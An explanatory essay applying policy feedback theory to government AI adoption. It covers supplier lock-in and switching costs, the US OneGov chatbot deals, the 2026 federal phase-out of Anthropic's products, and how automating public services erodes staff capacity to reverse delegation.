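# How Early AI Adoption Policies Shape the Interest Groups and Public Attitudes That Later Decide AI Policy

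## What policy feedback is

Policy feedback is the effect of an existing policy on later politics, and through politics on later policy. Political scientists developed the idea mainly by studying pensions, veterans' benefits and other social programmes, some of which became very hard to cut once enough people relied on them. It applies to artificial intelligence (AI) because governments not only regulate the technology but also buy AI systems for their own offices, subsidise firms that adopt them, and automate public services. Such measures are adoption policies, which increase the use of AI and leave some people and organisations better off and others worse off. Many of them will still be there when the government next faces a decision about delegation, which means handing a further task or decision from people to an AI system. Policy feedback theory can at least help organise the question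 of whether early adoption policies change who takes part in that decision and what they want from it.

### Policies as causes

Political scientists long treated policy as the result of pressure from voters, parties and interest groups. E. E. Schattschneider, who studied the politics of tariffs, reversed this view in 1935 when he wrote that "new policies create a new politics". Few of his colleagues took up the idea at the time. A generation later, according to Campbell's (2012) review of the field, *Policy Makes Mass Politics*, Theodore Lowi and James Q. Wilson sorted policies into types and argued that each type produces its own pattern of political mobilisation.

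Theda Skocpol's *Protecting Soldiers and Mothers* (1992), a history of early American social policy, gives a detailed example of policy feedback. After the US Civil War, the federal government paid pensions to Union veterans. Congress then loosened the rules, and veterans organised to ask for better terms. Their main organisation, the Grand Army of the Republic, gained members as the pensions grew. With more members, it took a keener interest in pension law and set up a committee in Washington to lobby Congress and the Pension Bureau. The Bureau became one of the largest and most active federal agencies, and its officials had their own reasons to want the programme to expand. Skocpol concluded that a policy can change which groups exist, what they want and what they can do, and that it can also change what the state has the staff and skills to do.

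Middle-class reformers came to see the pensions as a scandal of party patronage and opposed creating more like them. Campbell reports that this corrupt early system delayed universal public pensions in the United States for decades. The policy thus produced many defenders and, more slowly, opponents who influenced the next major decision.

### Two channels

Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, reviewed Skocpol's book and three others and objected that scholars were using one label for many different claims, some incompatible. He also criticized the typologies of Lowi and Wilson, arguing that a single policy has several politically important features whose effects depend on the surrounding parties and institutions. He proposed separating the mechanisms instead.

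Policies hand out resources and create incentives. Resource effects are the feedback that comes from the money, time, skills, jobs or legal rights that people and organisations get from a policy. Interpretive effects come from what people learn from a policy about government, about themselves and about who deserves help. Pierson distinguished how each mechanism affects government officials, interest groups and the mass public, which makes six pathways.

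| Who changes | Through resources | Through interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Officials and politicians | Agencies gain staff and specialised skills | Officials copy designs that seemed to work and avoid those that seemed to fail |
| Interest groups | Groups gain benefits to defend, openings to organise, funding and access | Groups draw lessons from past policy and work out whom to credit or blame |
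| The public | People make commitments that are costly to undo | People notice, or fail to notice, what government has done to them |

The best-developed research is on resources and interest groups. Benefits give people an obvious reason to organise, as they did for the Union veterans, but gaps in benefits can also help groups recruit members. AARP, the American lobby for older people, sold its members health insurance before there was any public scheme for them. When Congress created Medicare, the federal health insurance for the elderly, AARP sold policies to cover what Medicare left out, and people joined to get the insurance. In Sweden the government gave trade unions authority over unemployment funds, which gave workers a private reason to join a union. Bo Rothstein compared countries and found that union membership rose quickly and settled at a higher level where governments chose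 this design. Pierson also argues that a government taking on a complicated task often needs information or skilled staff that only the affected groups have, and that the more it depends on them, the more easily they turn their preferences into policy.

A policy's design helps determine which groups organise. In the 1930s the Swedish Social Democrats supported farm prices without controlling production, which appealed to small farmers and helped ally them with urban workers. American farm policy in the same decade mobilised affluent farmers, who had little interest in allying with labour. Policies can also lead their opponents to organise. The American regulatory laws of the early 1970s applied to many industries at once, so executives who had identified with their own industry began to see themselves as part of a single business community. David Vogel traces the formation or revival of groups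 such as the Business Roundtable to that change.

Interpretive effects are harder to predict and confirm. Hugh Heclo, who studied the welfare states of Britain and Sweden, found that officials who had used social insurance to cover one kind of lost income tended to use it again for others. The American reformers who reacted against Civil War pensions drew the opposite kind of lesson. Pierson objected that nobody could predict which lesson people would draw, because people disagree about what succeeded and what failed. He also suspected that officials sometimes cite the past to justify what they already meant to do.

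He found arguments about what the public can see more convincing. He drew on Douglas Arnold, who argued that people respond to an outcome only if they notice it and can trace it. Traceability is how easily people can link an outcome to a policy, and the policy to someone they can credit or blame. Tariffs, which Schattschneider studied, show why this matters. Producers see a direct link between a tariff and their profits and act on it, while consumers pay the higher price but seldom connect it with trade policy. The legislative history behind the costly American savings and loan failures was so tangled that even a furious taxpayer could hardly know which politicians to punish. Politicians understand this, and they prefer policies with early, obvious benefits and late costs that are hard to trace.

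Pierson acknowledged that although examples of feedback were easy to find and often persuasive, no one had measured how often it happens or under what conditions. Researchers have since studied it using natural experiments and surveys that follow the same people over time. Most of that work concerns social programmes in the United States and Europe.

### Social Security, step by step

Social Security, the federal old-age pension that Congress created in 1935, illustrates the whole process of policy feedback. Older Americans were once the least politically active age group and became the most active. Campbell, who wrote the main study of the case, attributes much of this change to the programme.

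Social Security gave older people money and, by making retirement possible for most of them, free time. Political activity takes both. Because their well-being depended visibly on a government programme, they followed politics more closely and grew more confident that government listened to people like them. The programme also created a new political identity, "Social Security recipient", and interest groups and parties had good reason to court the people who shared it. When politicians proposed cuts to Social Security and Medicare in the 1980s and 1990s, older people were the only age group to send surges of letters to their representatives, and the letters helped defeat the proposals.

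The effects are strongest among older people with low incomes, for whom the pension makes up a larger share of what they live on. In most political activity the better-off do more, so this opposite pattern suggests that the pension made older people more active, rather than other changes that happened as the programme grew, such as better health or more schooling.

A new policy's first defenders may well be its administrators, long before the public has formed any view of it. In its early years Social Security had few recipients and so almost no constituency, meaning a group with a shared stake in a policy that can act politically to keep, extend or end it. When the programme met opposition from inside and outside the government during the Second World War, the officials who ran it protected it, and the pensioners' lobby came later.

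Social Security is also protected by the way it is financed, even without a lobby. Since 1939 it has worked on a pay-as-you-go basis, with today's workers paying for today's pensions. Replacing it with private accounts would require one generation of workers to pay twice, for their parents' retirement and for their own. Pierson attributes much of Ronald Reagan's failure to restructure public pensions to this double payment. Margaret Thatcher shifted British pensions a long way towards private provision, which was easier because governments there had alternated so often that no comparable scheme had matured. Social Security is an example of lock-in, in which the burden of leaving a policy or system has become so great that it continues even if a better one exists. Economists trace lock-in to set-up costs, learning, coordination and expectations. Leaving remains possible, but the alternative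 tends to drop out of discussion, so an observer looking for political conflict finds none.

### The G.I. Bill and the citizen

Pensioners who defend their pensions are predictably acting in their own interest, so the G.I. Bill is a more interesting example. Congress passed it in 1944 to offer veterans returning from the Second World War education and training, unemployment benefits and cheap loans. *The Creation of the G.I. Bill of Rights of 1944* (Mettler, 2009) reports that 51 percent of veterans used the educational provisions, with 2.2 million attending college or graduate school and 5.6 million receiving vocational or on-the-job training.

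Mettler (2002), in *Bringing the State Back In to Civic Engagement*, collected new survey and interview data to study whether the G.I. Bill's education and training benefits affected veterans' later membership in civic organisations and their political activity. According to her short summary of the research, *How the G.I. Bill Built the Middle Class and Enhanced Democracy*, veterans who had used the benefits reported involvement in 50 percent more civic associations than veterans who had not. They were also significantly more active in politics, and some joined the civil rights movement.

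The G.I. Bill worked through both of Pierson's channels. The education it provided was a resource that equipped veterans to take part in civic life. Its interpretive effect was what Mettler called reciprocity. Veterans felt that the country had given them an opportunity they had no reason to expect, and that they owed something back. That obligation did not require them to defend the G.I. Bill, and much of their civic activity had nothing to do with it.

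Americans who came of age in the Depression and the war were known for joining organizations, and Mettler and Welch (2004) note in *Civic Generation* that their deaths are one of the chief explanations for the later decline of American community life. Comparing veterans with other veterans keeps this generation's general habit of joining from being mistaken for an effect of the law. But veterans chose whether to use the benefits, and the sort of man who enrols in a course may also be the sort who joins a club.

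Programmes can also push people out of politics. American cash welfare paid too little to help recipients participate, and it gave caseworkers wide control over each family's benefits. Joe Soss found that recipients who experienced that control as arbitrary came to distrust government in general, and they took part in politics even less than their low incomes would predict.

Opinions have proved harder to change than behaviour. In 2003 Congress added drug coverage to Medicare, to be provided by private insurers. Campbell and Morgan compared older people who enrolled in the private plans with those who did not, before and after the change, and found no change in their views on what government ought to provide. The welfare reform of 1996 introduced the time limits and work requirements that the public had said it wanted, yet Soss and Sanford Schram found that the public felt no warmer afterwards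 towards the programme, its recipients or the Democratic Party. Campbell offers two explanations. People form political attitudes early, through upbringing, group loyalty and party, and a change in programme rules has little effect on them. Many people may also never have heard that the rules had changed.

### Feedback that strengthens a policy and feedback that weakens it

Self-reinforcing feedback consists of a policy's effects that help it last or grow, while self-undermining feedback consists of those that help weaken, replace or end it. The political scientists Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver took up these terms in 2015. They are clearer than "positive" and "negative" feedback, which different schools of thought define differently.

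Scholars in Skocpol's and Pierson's tradition, who study how institutions develop over long periods, call feedback positive when it keeps a policy stable or helps it expand. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, whose theory of punctuated equilibrium describes long periods of stability broken by bursts of change, take their terms from systems theory. They call feedback negative when it returns a disturbed system to its earlier state, as a thermostat does, and positive when one change sets off further changes. When pensioners defeat a proposed cut, the first group would therefore call it positive feedback and the second would call it negative. Campbell calls feedback positive when a policy raises people's participation and sense of worth as citizens, and negative when it lowers them.

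A single policy often has both kinds of effect, and the balance between them can shift. Grace Skogstad's study of European biofuels policy (2017) found that farmers, manufacturers and environmental groups all supported it in the early years. As evidence accumulated that biofuels affected land use and food prices, part of that coalition turned against the policy, and the European Union reduced its support without ending it. Groups that a policy harms can also be slow to recognise the harm. Leah Stokes found that US fossil fuel companies and electric utilities underestimated state clean energy laws when legislatures passed them, partly because the laws were complicated and new. The companies mobilised harder against the laws once they realised what the laws would cost them.

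Later scholarship sorts the mechanisms of feedback into five families, most of which can work in either direction:

- Economic returns: people and firms invest in ways that suit the existing policy, so that leaving it becomes more expensive with time, unless the returns are flat or falling, in which case leaving is cheap.
- Social and political mechanisms: a group that receives concentrated benefits gains both a motive and the means to defend them, while a group that bears concentrated losses has a motive to build a coalition for change.
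- Informational mechanisms: what officials and voters hear about a policy's results, how much attention they can spare for it, and whether they think its beneficiaries deserve help all affect which alternatives they consider.
- Fiscal mechanisms: a programme with its own earmarked revenue draws little scrutiny from budget offices, and a programme whose costs climb quickly can crowd out others or invite cuts to itself.
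- State capacity: agencies and contractors that run a programme well tend to argue for more of it, whereas an agency without the resources for its task produces visible failures that cost the programme its support.

### The chain applied to AI

Suppose a benefits agency buys an AI system to rank applications but leaves the decisions to its caseworkers. The purchase is the adoption policy. The supplier now has public revenue and wants more of it. The managers who championed the system have a budget, a team and some of their reputation depending on it. Caseworkers have learned a new tool and may have lost colleagues. Applicants get a faster answer or an unexplained refusal, and may not know that software was involved.

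A few years later the agency considers letting the system reject applications without a caseworker. The supplier and the managers enter that discussion with money, performance figures and a working relationship, while some of the staff who might have objected have left. The applicants with the most to lose do not know one another, and few can trace a refusal to the system, let alone to the person who bought it. All of this favours further delegation, which makes the policy self-reinforcing. But people whom the system wrongly refused might find each other through a lawyer or a newspaper and organise against the next proposal, so the first purchase would have created its own opposition. A safeguard, meaning a rule that keeps people able to check, contest or reverse what the agency has delegated, could also change the outcome. A right of appeal, for example, gives applicants a way to contest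 a refusal, and an appeal reveals the system's part in it.

Applying policy feedback theory to AI adoption is mostly inference so far. The evidence for each step comes from other policies, and the best-studied ones are unlike buying software. Social Security pays cash to millions of people who know where it comes from, while a government AI contract pays a few firms and changes a procedure that most citizens never see. If the theory applies to AI at all, the effects on suppliers and agencies should appear first and be strongest, and the effects on the public should stay weak until a failure makes the system visible.

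Pierson expected policy feedback to matter most where interest groups are not yet well established, because a small early advantage tends to grow. Starting a rival organisation is expensive, and people prefer to join one that already works. AI policy fits that description only in part. People subject to automated decisions have had little time to organise, but the large technology companies had money and lobbyists well before public agencies bought AI from them.

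Policy feedback can be difficult to distinguish from the power an interest group already had. For example, truckers and motorists in one country might win a fuel tax that the government must spend on roads, and twenty years later that country might spend more on roads than its neighbour. The earmarked tax may have sustained the spending, or the truckers may have been strong on both occasions. The same uncertainty would arise if the AI industry won a subsidy now and looser limits on delegation later. To call the looser limits feedback, one would have to show that the subsidy helped bring them about by creating, enlarging or weakening a group, or by changing a belief.

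## How government purchases of AI tie agencies to suppliers

Buying AI pays a supplier, but it also changes how an agency works. The largest AI companies were already well organised, so policy feedback is more likely to start inside the agency. Managers, technicians and ordinary staff who had no interest in any AI company's success can gain one within months, even under a contract that costs almost nothing.

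### Why the first purchase favours the next

Pierson explained lock-in with the idea of increasing returns, which he took from the economist Brian Arthur's work on how one technology comes to beat its rivals. A choice has increasing returns when each step makes the next step in the same direction more attractive relative to the alternatives. Arthur traced such returns to set-up costs, learning, coordination and adaptive expectations. The imaginary benefits agency that buys a system to rank applications would face all four.

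The agency's set-up costs come from connecting the system to the case records, testing it, and getting approval from the security and privacy staff. The agency cannot recover that money if it switches suppliers, and the new supplier would have to do the work again. Caseworkers also learn as they use the system. They discover which applications it ranks badly, save the instructions that give good results, and rearrange their day around it. Much of this knowledge is useless with another product, and they may get worse at ranking applications by hand.

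Coordination effects depend on other users. If the housing office and the tax office join an agency's platform, all three can exchange files, train staff together and share a support contract, and an agency that leaves alone loses these benefits. Adaptive expectations are beliefs that a system will last, which lead people to act in ways that help it last. If the finance ministry expects the system to save twenty salaries and cuts them from next year's budget, the agency will need new money to return to its old procedure, so it will probably keep the system even if the savings are smaller than the ministry expected.

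How tightly an AI purchase ties an agency to its supplier depends on the product. A browser-based chatbot with no connection to the agency's records needs little setup, and people keep using it mainly out of habit. A system that reads case files and writes results back into them is much harder to remove.

### When leaving pays

An agency that weighs the costs will leave a supplier only if it expects to save more over its planning period than its switching cost, which is the money, time and disruption involved in moving to another system. If a rival is cheaper by *s* dollars a year, the agency plans *T* years ahead and switching costs *C*, the agency leaves when *s* × *T* > *C*.

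In a hypothetical example, a rival supplier offers an agency an equally good AI system for $2 million a year less than it pays now. The agency plans five years ahead, so it expects to save $10 million before switching costs. If it has used its current system for one year, switching would cost $4 million, so it leaves and comes out $6 million ahead. If it has used the system for four years, its staff have built hundreds of routines on it and switching would cost $12 million, so the agency stays, even though the rival's offer is the same.

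| Invented example | After one year of use | After four years of use |
|---|---|---|
| Saving from the rival over five years | $10 million | $10 million |
| Switching cost | $4 million | $12 million |
| Gain or loss from leaving | $6 million gain | $2 million loss |
| Most that the present supplier can charge above the rival's price without losing the agency | $0.8 million a year | $2.4 million a year |

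The last row is the switching cost divided by five years. A supplier that foresees this cost has good reason to sell the first year at a loss. But a rival can also accept an early loss by offering to pay for the move, which lowers *C*. Switching costs therefore protect a supplier less when several well-funded companies want the same customer.

The rule treats an agency as one decision-maker with one budget, but in practice the manager who runs a change of supplier bears the disruption this year, while the savings may go to the treasury later. A manager who expects to change jobs in two years will count only $4 million of savings, which is not enough to justify leaving the supplier even after one year of use. Agencies will therefore probably stay with a supplier more often than the government as a whole would choose.

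### Chatbots for a dollar

The US government has done something close to this on a very large scale. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for other federal agencies, runs a programme called OneGov, which replaces many separate software deals with single government-wide ones. In August 2025 GSA (2025) announced that any federal agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's chatbot for large organisations, for $1. According to MeriTalk's *GSA OneGov Lines Up $1 Pricing on ChatGPT for Feds*, the price covered a year, with unlimited use of advanced models for a further 60 days, introductory training and a community for government users. Within a week GSA (2025) announced the same price for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. That offer extended to Congress and the courts and included technical help to build Claude into their work.

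Google sold Gemini to government agencies for $0.47 per agency. Microsoft made its Copilot assistant free for up to 12 months to agencies that already held G5, its top government licence, and offered some other discounts for up to 36 months. Quartz's *Microsoft joins Google in offering billions in cloud discounts* predicted that once Copilot was part of daily work, agencies would have no real choice but to pay the renewal price.

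These terms affect each source of increasing returns. The technical help reduced agencies' set-up costs, the training sped up learning, and a government-wide platform with its own user community encouraged coordination. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) reports that by May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI under OneGov, and GSA counted about 3.4 million people with access. The article does not give the number of regular federal users. OpenAI reported over a million users across federal, state and local government.

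Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thinks the deals may tie agencies to one product through habit rather than by technical means. She told a George Mason University webinar that most people stay with a tool because moving is "such a pain". In a March 2026 paper, she argued that the real drawbacks, including dependence and a weaker bargaining position, appear after the promotional price has won agencies over. She warned that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal." US procurement rules already warn officials about companies that bid below cost to win a contract and then recover the loss on later ones.

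The OpenAI, Google and Anthropic deals were due to end on September 30, 2026. A month earlier, the conditions on the website of Carahsoft, the distributor, were vague. Gemini customers would have to renew at a per-user price, ChatGPT subscriptions would not renew automatically, and Anthropic's page listed no renewal price. Before the deadline, GSA announced new 27-month terms for ChatGPT, starting October 1, 2026. Agencies get half off the normal price per token, a small unit of text that suppliers use to measure what a model reads and writes. They pay no platform fee and have no minimum order or spending commitment. State, local and tribal governments can buy on the same terms.

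For ChatGPT, at least, this is better for the buyer than the warnings suggested. Agencies can stop using it if they want, and they have a discount until the end of 2028. The agreement does raise the price from a flat dollar to an amount that grows with use. It also gives OpenAI an incentive to get agencies to delegate more, because each additional task cost it money under the flat price but brings in revenue once agencies pay by the token. Evidence on how many agencies stay, and how much they spend, will take a year or more to appear.

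OneGov has also given GSA claimed savings to defend. The agency credits the programme with saving about $1.68 billion, including about $1.4 billion from the AI agreements. GSA does not explain in its announcement what it measured these savings against. A discount from a list price saves money only if agencies would otherwise have paid that price, and many would probably have bought nothing.

The British government has made looser agreements, signing non-binding memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. These set out ways to use AI in public services but don't commit the government to buying anything. Such agreements may shape officials' expectations and give a company useful contacts, but on their own they don't create set-up costs or habits among staff.

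### An order to leave

Lock-in is usually hard to observe, because an agency that keeps a supplier might find it too difficult to switch or might just be satisfied. In 2026 the US government accidentally created a test of lock-in by ordering its agencies to stop using one supplier.

Anthropic announced a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025, and Claude was the first AI model on the department's classified networks. OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI also had contracts with the department, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026), and xAI gained approval for classified work in late February 2026. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the department insisted on being able to use Claude for all lawful purposes. When the talks broke down,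 President Trump ordered the whole federal government to stop using Anthropic's products. He gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out, according to Ma's *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred defense contractors from using its products in military work.

The Departments of State, the Treasury, and Health and Human Services stopped using Anthropic's products by the Monday after the order of Friday, February 27, according to Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute* (2026). Other civilian agencies had mostly used Claude for tasks that another chatbot could take over. FedScoop found the Commerce Department using it for reports and charts, and an Energy Department laboratory trying it out as a coding assistant. GSA removed Anthropic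 from its catalogue and its AI platform on the day of the order, and restored it after a federal judge in California suspended the order on March 26, as GSA (2026) confirmed. Agencies were therefore free to return within a few weeks. A department's statement that it has stopped using a product does not show how much its work suffered.

The Pentagon's exit was much slower. Just before the ban, Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) cited sources who said the military would need three months or longer to get a comparable tool back onto its classified networks. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on the old model takes far longer.

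Three weeks into the phase-out, Reuters interviewed Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors. Its report, published in Air Force Times as *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), contains examples of each of Arthur's sources of increasing returns. The set-up costs included security approval. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. On learning, one contractor said that the department's career IT staff hated the order because they had "finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". Developers stood to lose the agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) they had built to search large collections of data.

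Coordination problems centred on the Maven Smart System, a platform that Palantir runs for the military to organise intelligence and identify targets. Palantir had built many of Maven's workflows with Anthropic's coding tool and would have to rebuild parts of the software. Many analysts work in Maven, and some allied governments share intelligence through it, so changing it affects them all. Anthropic also benefited from expectations that it might stay or return. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, expecting the two sides to settle before the deadline, and contractors wondered whether to stop using Anthropic's products in a way that would let them resume quickly.

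The deadline passed in late August. On September 10 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology official, told reporters that about 90 percent of the work had moved to other suppliers and that the Maven work had moved months earlier (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On October 5 the department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that staff were still using Claude the week before, including for operations against Iran, and several described it as part of Maven (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, republished by MyJoyOnline). Both accounts come from people who are anonymous or have a stake in the matter, and no public evidence shows which is right. Either way, the exit took just over seven months, about five weeks longer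 than Hegseth had allowed.

Seven months is a long time for an organisation that can give orders to its staff, but it is well short of Saunders's estimate of 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon was locked in only in the sense that leaving was slow and expensive. Most agencies could not have done the same. The Defense Department had an enormous budget, rival companies eager for the work, and an order from the president. Under the switching-cost rule, an agency leaves when it expects to save money, but the Pentagon left for a political reason and accepted the cost. Neither Reuters nor the BBC gave a total for that cost.

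The resistance inside the department is the best available sign that a purchase can create a constituency. Some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement of Claude, in the words of a Pentagon technologist, and Anthropic did not need to organise them. But their attachment may not have come from policy feedback, since many officials thought Claude was the better product. Michael, who had an obvious interest in saying that the move had gone well, later claimed that Maven users who had tried newer versions of ChatGPT liked them "a lot better". If he is right, some of the earlier attachment was habit, or OpenAI had improved its product over the summer.

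Almost nobody seems to have treated the ban as a reason to use less AI. One official told Reuters that staff had gone back to doing some of Claude's tasks by hand in Excel, and called the whole change wasteful. The department then replaced Anthropic with other AI companies. An agency can therefore depend heavily on AI without depending much on any one supplier.

### Officials, consultants and vendors

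Daniel Béland and Michael Howlett, who study how governments choose their methods, use the term instrument constituency for a group united by support for a particular policy instrument. Its members may be officials, consultants, academics and companies, and they may have little else in common. Researchers first used the term for the supporters of emissions trading, who included economists, brokers and regulators. Unlike an ordinary lobby, an instrument constituency often starts with the solution and then looks for problems it could solve. If one use of the tool disappoints, its members can propose another.

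The $1 deals brought together people who could form such a group. OpenAI's partners in its deal included the consulting firms Slalom and Boston Consulting Group, according to AINews' *OpenAI Offers ChatGPT Enterprise to Federal Agencies for $1*. Companies that resell software to agencies can earn money by installing it and connecting it to other systems. GSA can cite its savings figures in support of the deals, and managers inside agencies now promote AI too. One defence official told Vincent that, to force his staff to learn, he would not see anyone who brought him a product they had not run through AI at least once.

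Filgueiras, in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, argues that adding AI to each stage of policymaking creates new kinds of policy advice and new activities based on instrument constituencies (groups with a stake in a particular policy tool). If so, the people who use AI to design and evaluate a programme would also have a professional interest in programmes that suit AI. These officials, consultants and suppliers share an interest in wider use of AI, but it is unclear whether they already act together politically, and nobody has yet linked their joint efforts to a later decision on delegating work to AI.

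The best study of consultants' influence, *Making Sense of AI Benefits* (Madan and Ashok, 2024), has mixed findings. It examines what leads Canadian public officials to believe that AI will be useful, using a survey with 272 responses and 38 interviews. It starts from institutional theory, which holds that organisations adopt new practices partly because others expect them to. The analysis uses structural equation modelling, a statistical method for estimating relationships between things that a survey can measure only indirectly, such as pressure and belief.

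Pressure from consultants had a significant effect on every kind of institutional pressure in the model, but only one kind, the pressure to meet demands for services, had a significant effect on how beneficial officials thought AI would be. Madan and Ashok concluded that agencies' own needs drive early adoption of AI more than its promoters do.

Madan and Ashok's result is evidence against a simple story in which consultants talk governments into buying AI. Consultants may still have a less direct influence by changing how strongly officials feel pressure to improve services, which does affect officials' beliefs. But a survey taken at one time cannot establish whether the consultants or the pressure came first, and officials who already felt overloaded may have been more likely to call in consultants. They also studied beliefs before adoption, whereas an instrument constituency would have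 most influence afterwards, when its members have jobs, contracts and reputations to protect.

### How an agency can stay free to leave

Competition among suppliers is an agency's simplest protection against dependence on one of them. Michael told Vincent that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely solely on one model, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic, because the leading company changes from month to month. He had already said on a podcast in March that he wanted all the suppliers on the classified networks (Fortune, 2026). He also worried that a rogue developer could "poison" a model that the military depended on. Keeping several suppliers approved costs more at first, since each needs its own certification and support. But an agency that later switches has already paid much of the set-up cost, and staff who have used two or three tools have less to relearn.

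Short contracts help for a similar reason. In the invented example, the agency had to act in the first year, while switching cost $4 million, and a one-year contract makes someone review the choice when it ends. The dollar deals lasted about a year, but millions of staff had started using the tools by then, so an agency that let its deal lapse would have had to take the tools away from them. Some staff might have kept using them anyway. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters survey in which 27 percent of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation had not approved. A short contract protects an agency only if the agency has prepared an alternative before the contract ends.

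Tillipman advised agencies to settle the terms for leaving a supplier while they could still bargain. An agency could ask for a binding price after the promotion, the right to take its data with it, and help with the move. Governments have tended to do this late. Tillipman (2026) wrote in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* that the US administration spent eight months telling agencies to adopt AI quickly and leave governance until later. When GSA did draft a standard contract clause for AI, she thought it had identified the right problem but gone much too far.

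Both the United States and the European Union have rules against lock-in. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-25-22 on buying AI. It directs agencies to guard against dependence on one vendor through contract terms on data and model portability, knowledge transfer and clear pricing. GSA's announcement of the new ChatGPT agreement cites the memorandum but does not list portability among the terms. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to let customers move their data to a competitor, and it phases out the fees that providers charge for this.

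A benefits agency that can export every case file may still lose the instructions its caseworkers refined, the agents they built and the system's record of earlier work when it changes suppliers. InnovateUS's *How Governments Are Buying AI Now*, a training course for public officials, lists non-portable agents, memory and workflows among the risks of buying AI. No rule can make staff habits portable, but an agency can keep its instructions in a common format and write down what each workflow is for.

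Agencies also face a trade-off between making full use of a system and being able to leave it. Another defence official complained to Vincent that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, offered no way to build agents or connect the models to an inbox. The official could do in 20 minutes at home, with a Claude subscription, what took four hours on government systems. The Pentagon could replace a model on such a platform fairly easily because so little depends on it. Adding the connections that staff want will make the platform more useful, but it will also make the models more expensive to replace.

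Competition between suppliers does little to limit how much work agencies delegate. The Pentagon's ability to turn to other companies gave it more bargaining power over Anthropic, which it used to reject limits on what the military could do with AI. OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to allow any lawful use, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he shared Anthropic's objections. When several suppliers compete for the same agency, each has a reason to offer lower prices and fewer restrictions. They also all gain if the agency hands over more of its work, and they can pursue that shared interest through election spending and in the next contract, whichever of them wins it.

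## What happens when automation replaces public staff

An agency that has prepared to switch AI suppliers can do so in months, but replacing an AI system with people takes much longer if the staff who used to do the work have left. Automating a public service also removes staff who could have argued for leaving decisions to people. In the classic cases of policy feedback, by contrast, a new programme hired staff who then fought to keep it.

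### How staff defend a programme

The officials who protected Social Security during the Second World War went on to expand it, as Martha Derthick documented in a 1979 study. Advisory councils regularly reviewed Social Security and recommended changes, and the officials shaped what the councils discussed. The officials also lobbied Congress and several presidents for a larger programme, and later for Medicare. Wilbur Cohen, one of Social Security's architects, expected to add to it in slices that would eventually make "a nice sandwich". The officials' salaries, expertise and standing in Washington came from the programme they were promoting.

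Programmes with few staff seem to be easier to end. Jake Haselswerdt found that old American tax breaks were more vulnerable to elimination than old spending programmes. One reason, he suggested, is that an old spending programme usually has a large, organised staff with allies in Congress, whereas Treasury officials dislike tax breaks of any age. A fully automated benefit would resemble a tax break in having hardly any staff. Automation could therefore weaken the defence of the benefit itself as well as the defence of human decisions. This is an inference from tax policy, and claimants might defend a generous benefit well without staff.

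The caseworkers in the imaginary benefits agency have reason to oppose letting the system reject applications alone, because their jobs are at stake and they see its mistakes. Unlike the applicants, they know one another, and many already belong to a union. But their interests only partly overlap with the applicants'. The welfare recipients whom Joe Soss studied distrusted government because of how caseworkers had treated them, and some might have preferred a machine. A caseworkers' union defends its members' role in the decision, which can protect applicants but can also protect bad practice.

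### Who remains after the cuts

After an agency automates its claims processing, the people who still work on claims have little reason to ask for the old arrangement back. The managers who run the system now depend on it for their careers. Technical contractors maintain it and know how it works. Some caseworkers stay to handle the applications that the system cannot settle, and they may prefer this work to the routine claims they used to process.

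Budget officials may be the most important defenders of automation, because they have already counted the savings. The Dutch government announced on October 26, 2026 that it would cut about 25,000 civil service jobs with the help of AI. According to The Straits Times' *Dutch government plans to cut 25,000 jobs in AI-led overhaul* (2026), it wants to save €900 million a year by 2027 and €3.5 billion a year from 2035. The cabinet will not present its plans for using AI until early 2027, so it set the savings target before the plan that is supposed to produce the savings, an example of adaptive expectations.

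### How an office loses the ability to go back

In a hypothetical example of how the loss builds up, an office has 1,000 caseworkers who each decide 500 applications a year, 500,000 in total. It then buys a system that settles most applications and, over several years, cuts its caseworkers to 300, who handle the exceptions.

If the office cuts staff by not replacing retirees, it loses its most experienced caseworkers. The younger ones who stay see only difficult or unusual cases. New recruits never spend a year on ordinary claims, which is how their predecessors learned to recognise unusual ones.

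The office then becomes less able to check the system. Finding a wrongful refusal requires someone who can decide the case independently and has time to do it. The remaining 300 staff are busy with exceptions, so they review few of the system's ordinary decisions, and its recorded error rate may stay low because hardly anyone is looking for errors. The office also depends more on its supplier to explain what the system does, which gives the supplier the kind of influence over policy that Pierson described.

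Suppose a court orders the office to stop using the system. The 300 caseworkers can decide 150,000 applications a year by hand, which leaves 350,000 undecided in the first year. The office needs 700 more caseworkers and can train 150 a year, so rebuilding takes about 4.7 years if nobody leaves. If a tenth of the staff leave each year, it takes more than eight years.

| Invented example: caseworkers at the end of each year | Nobody leaves | A tenth leave each year |
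|---|---|---|
| Start | 300 | 300 |
| Year 1 | 450 | 420 |
| Year 3 | 750 | 625 |
| Year 5 | 1,000 | 791 |
| Year 8 | 1,000 | 983 |
| Year 9 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If 15 percent left each year, the office would never quite recover, because at 1,000 caseworkers it would lose 150 people a year, as many as it could train. Deeper cuts also slow rebuilding, because experienced staff have to train the recruits. If each experienced caseworker can train one recruit every two years, 300 of them can train 150 a year. An office cut to 100 could train only 50 a year at first.

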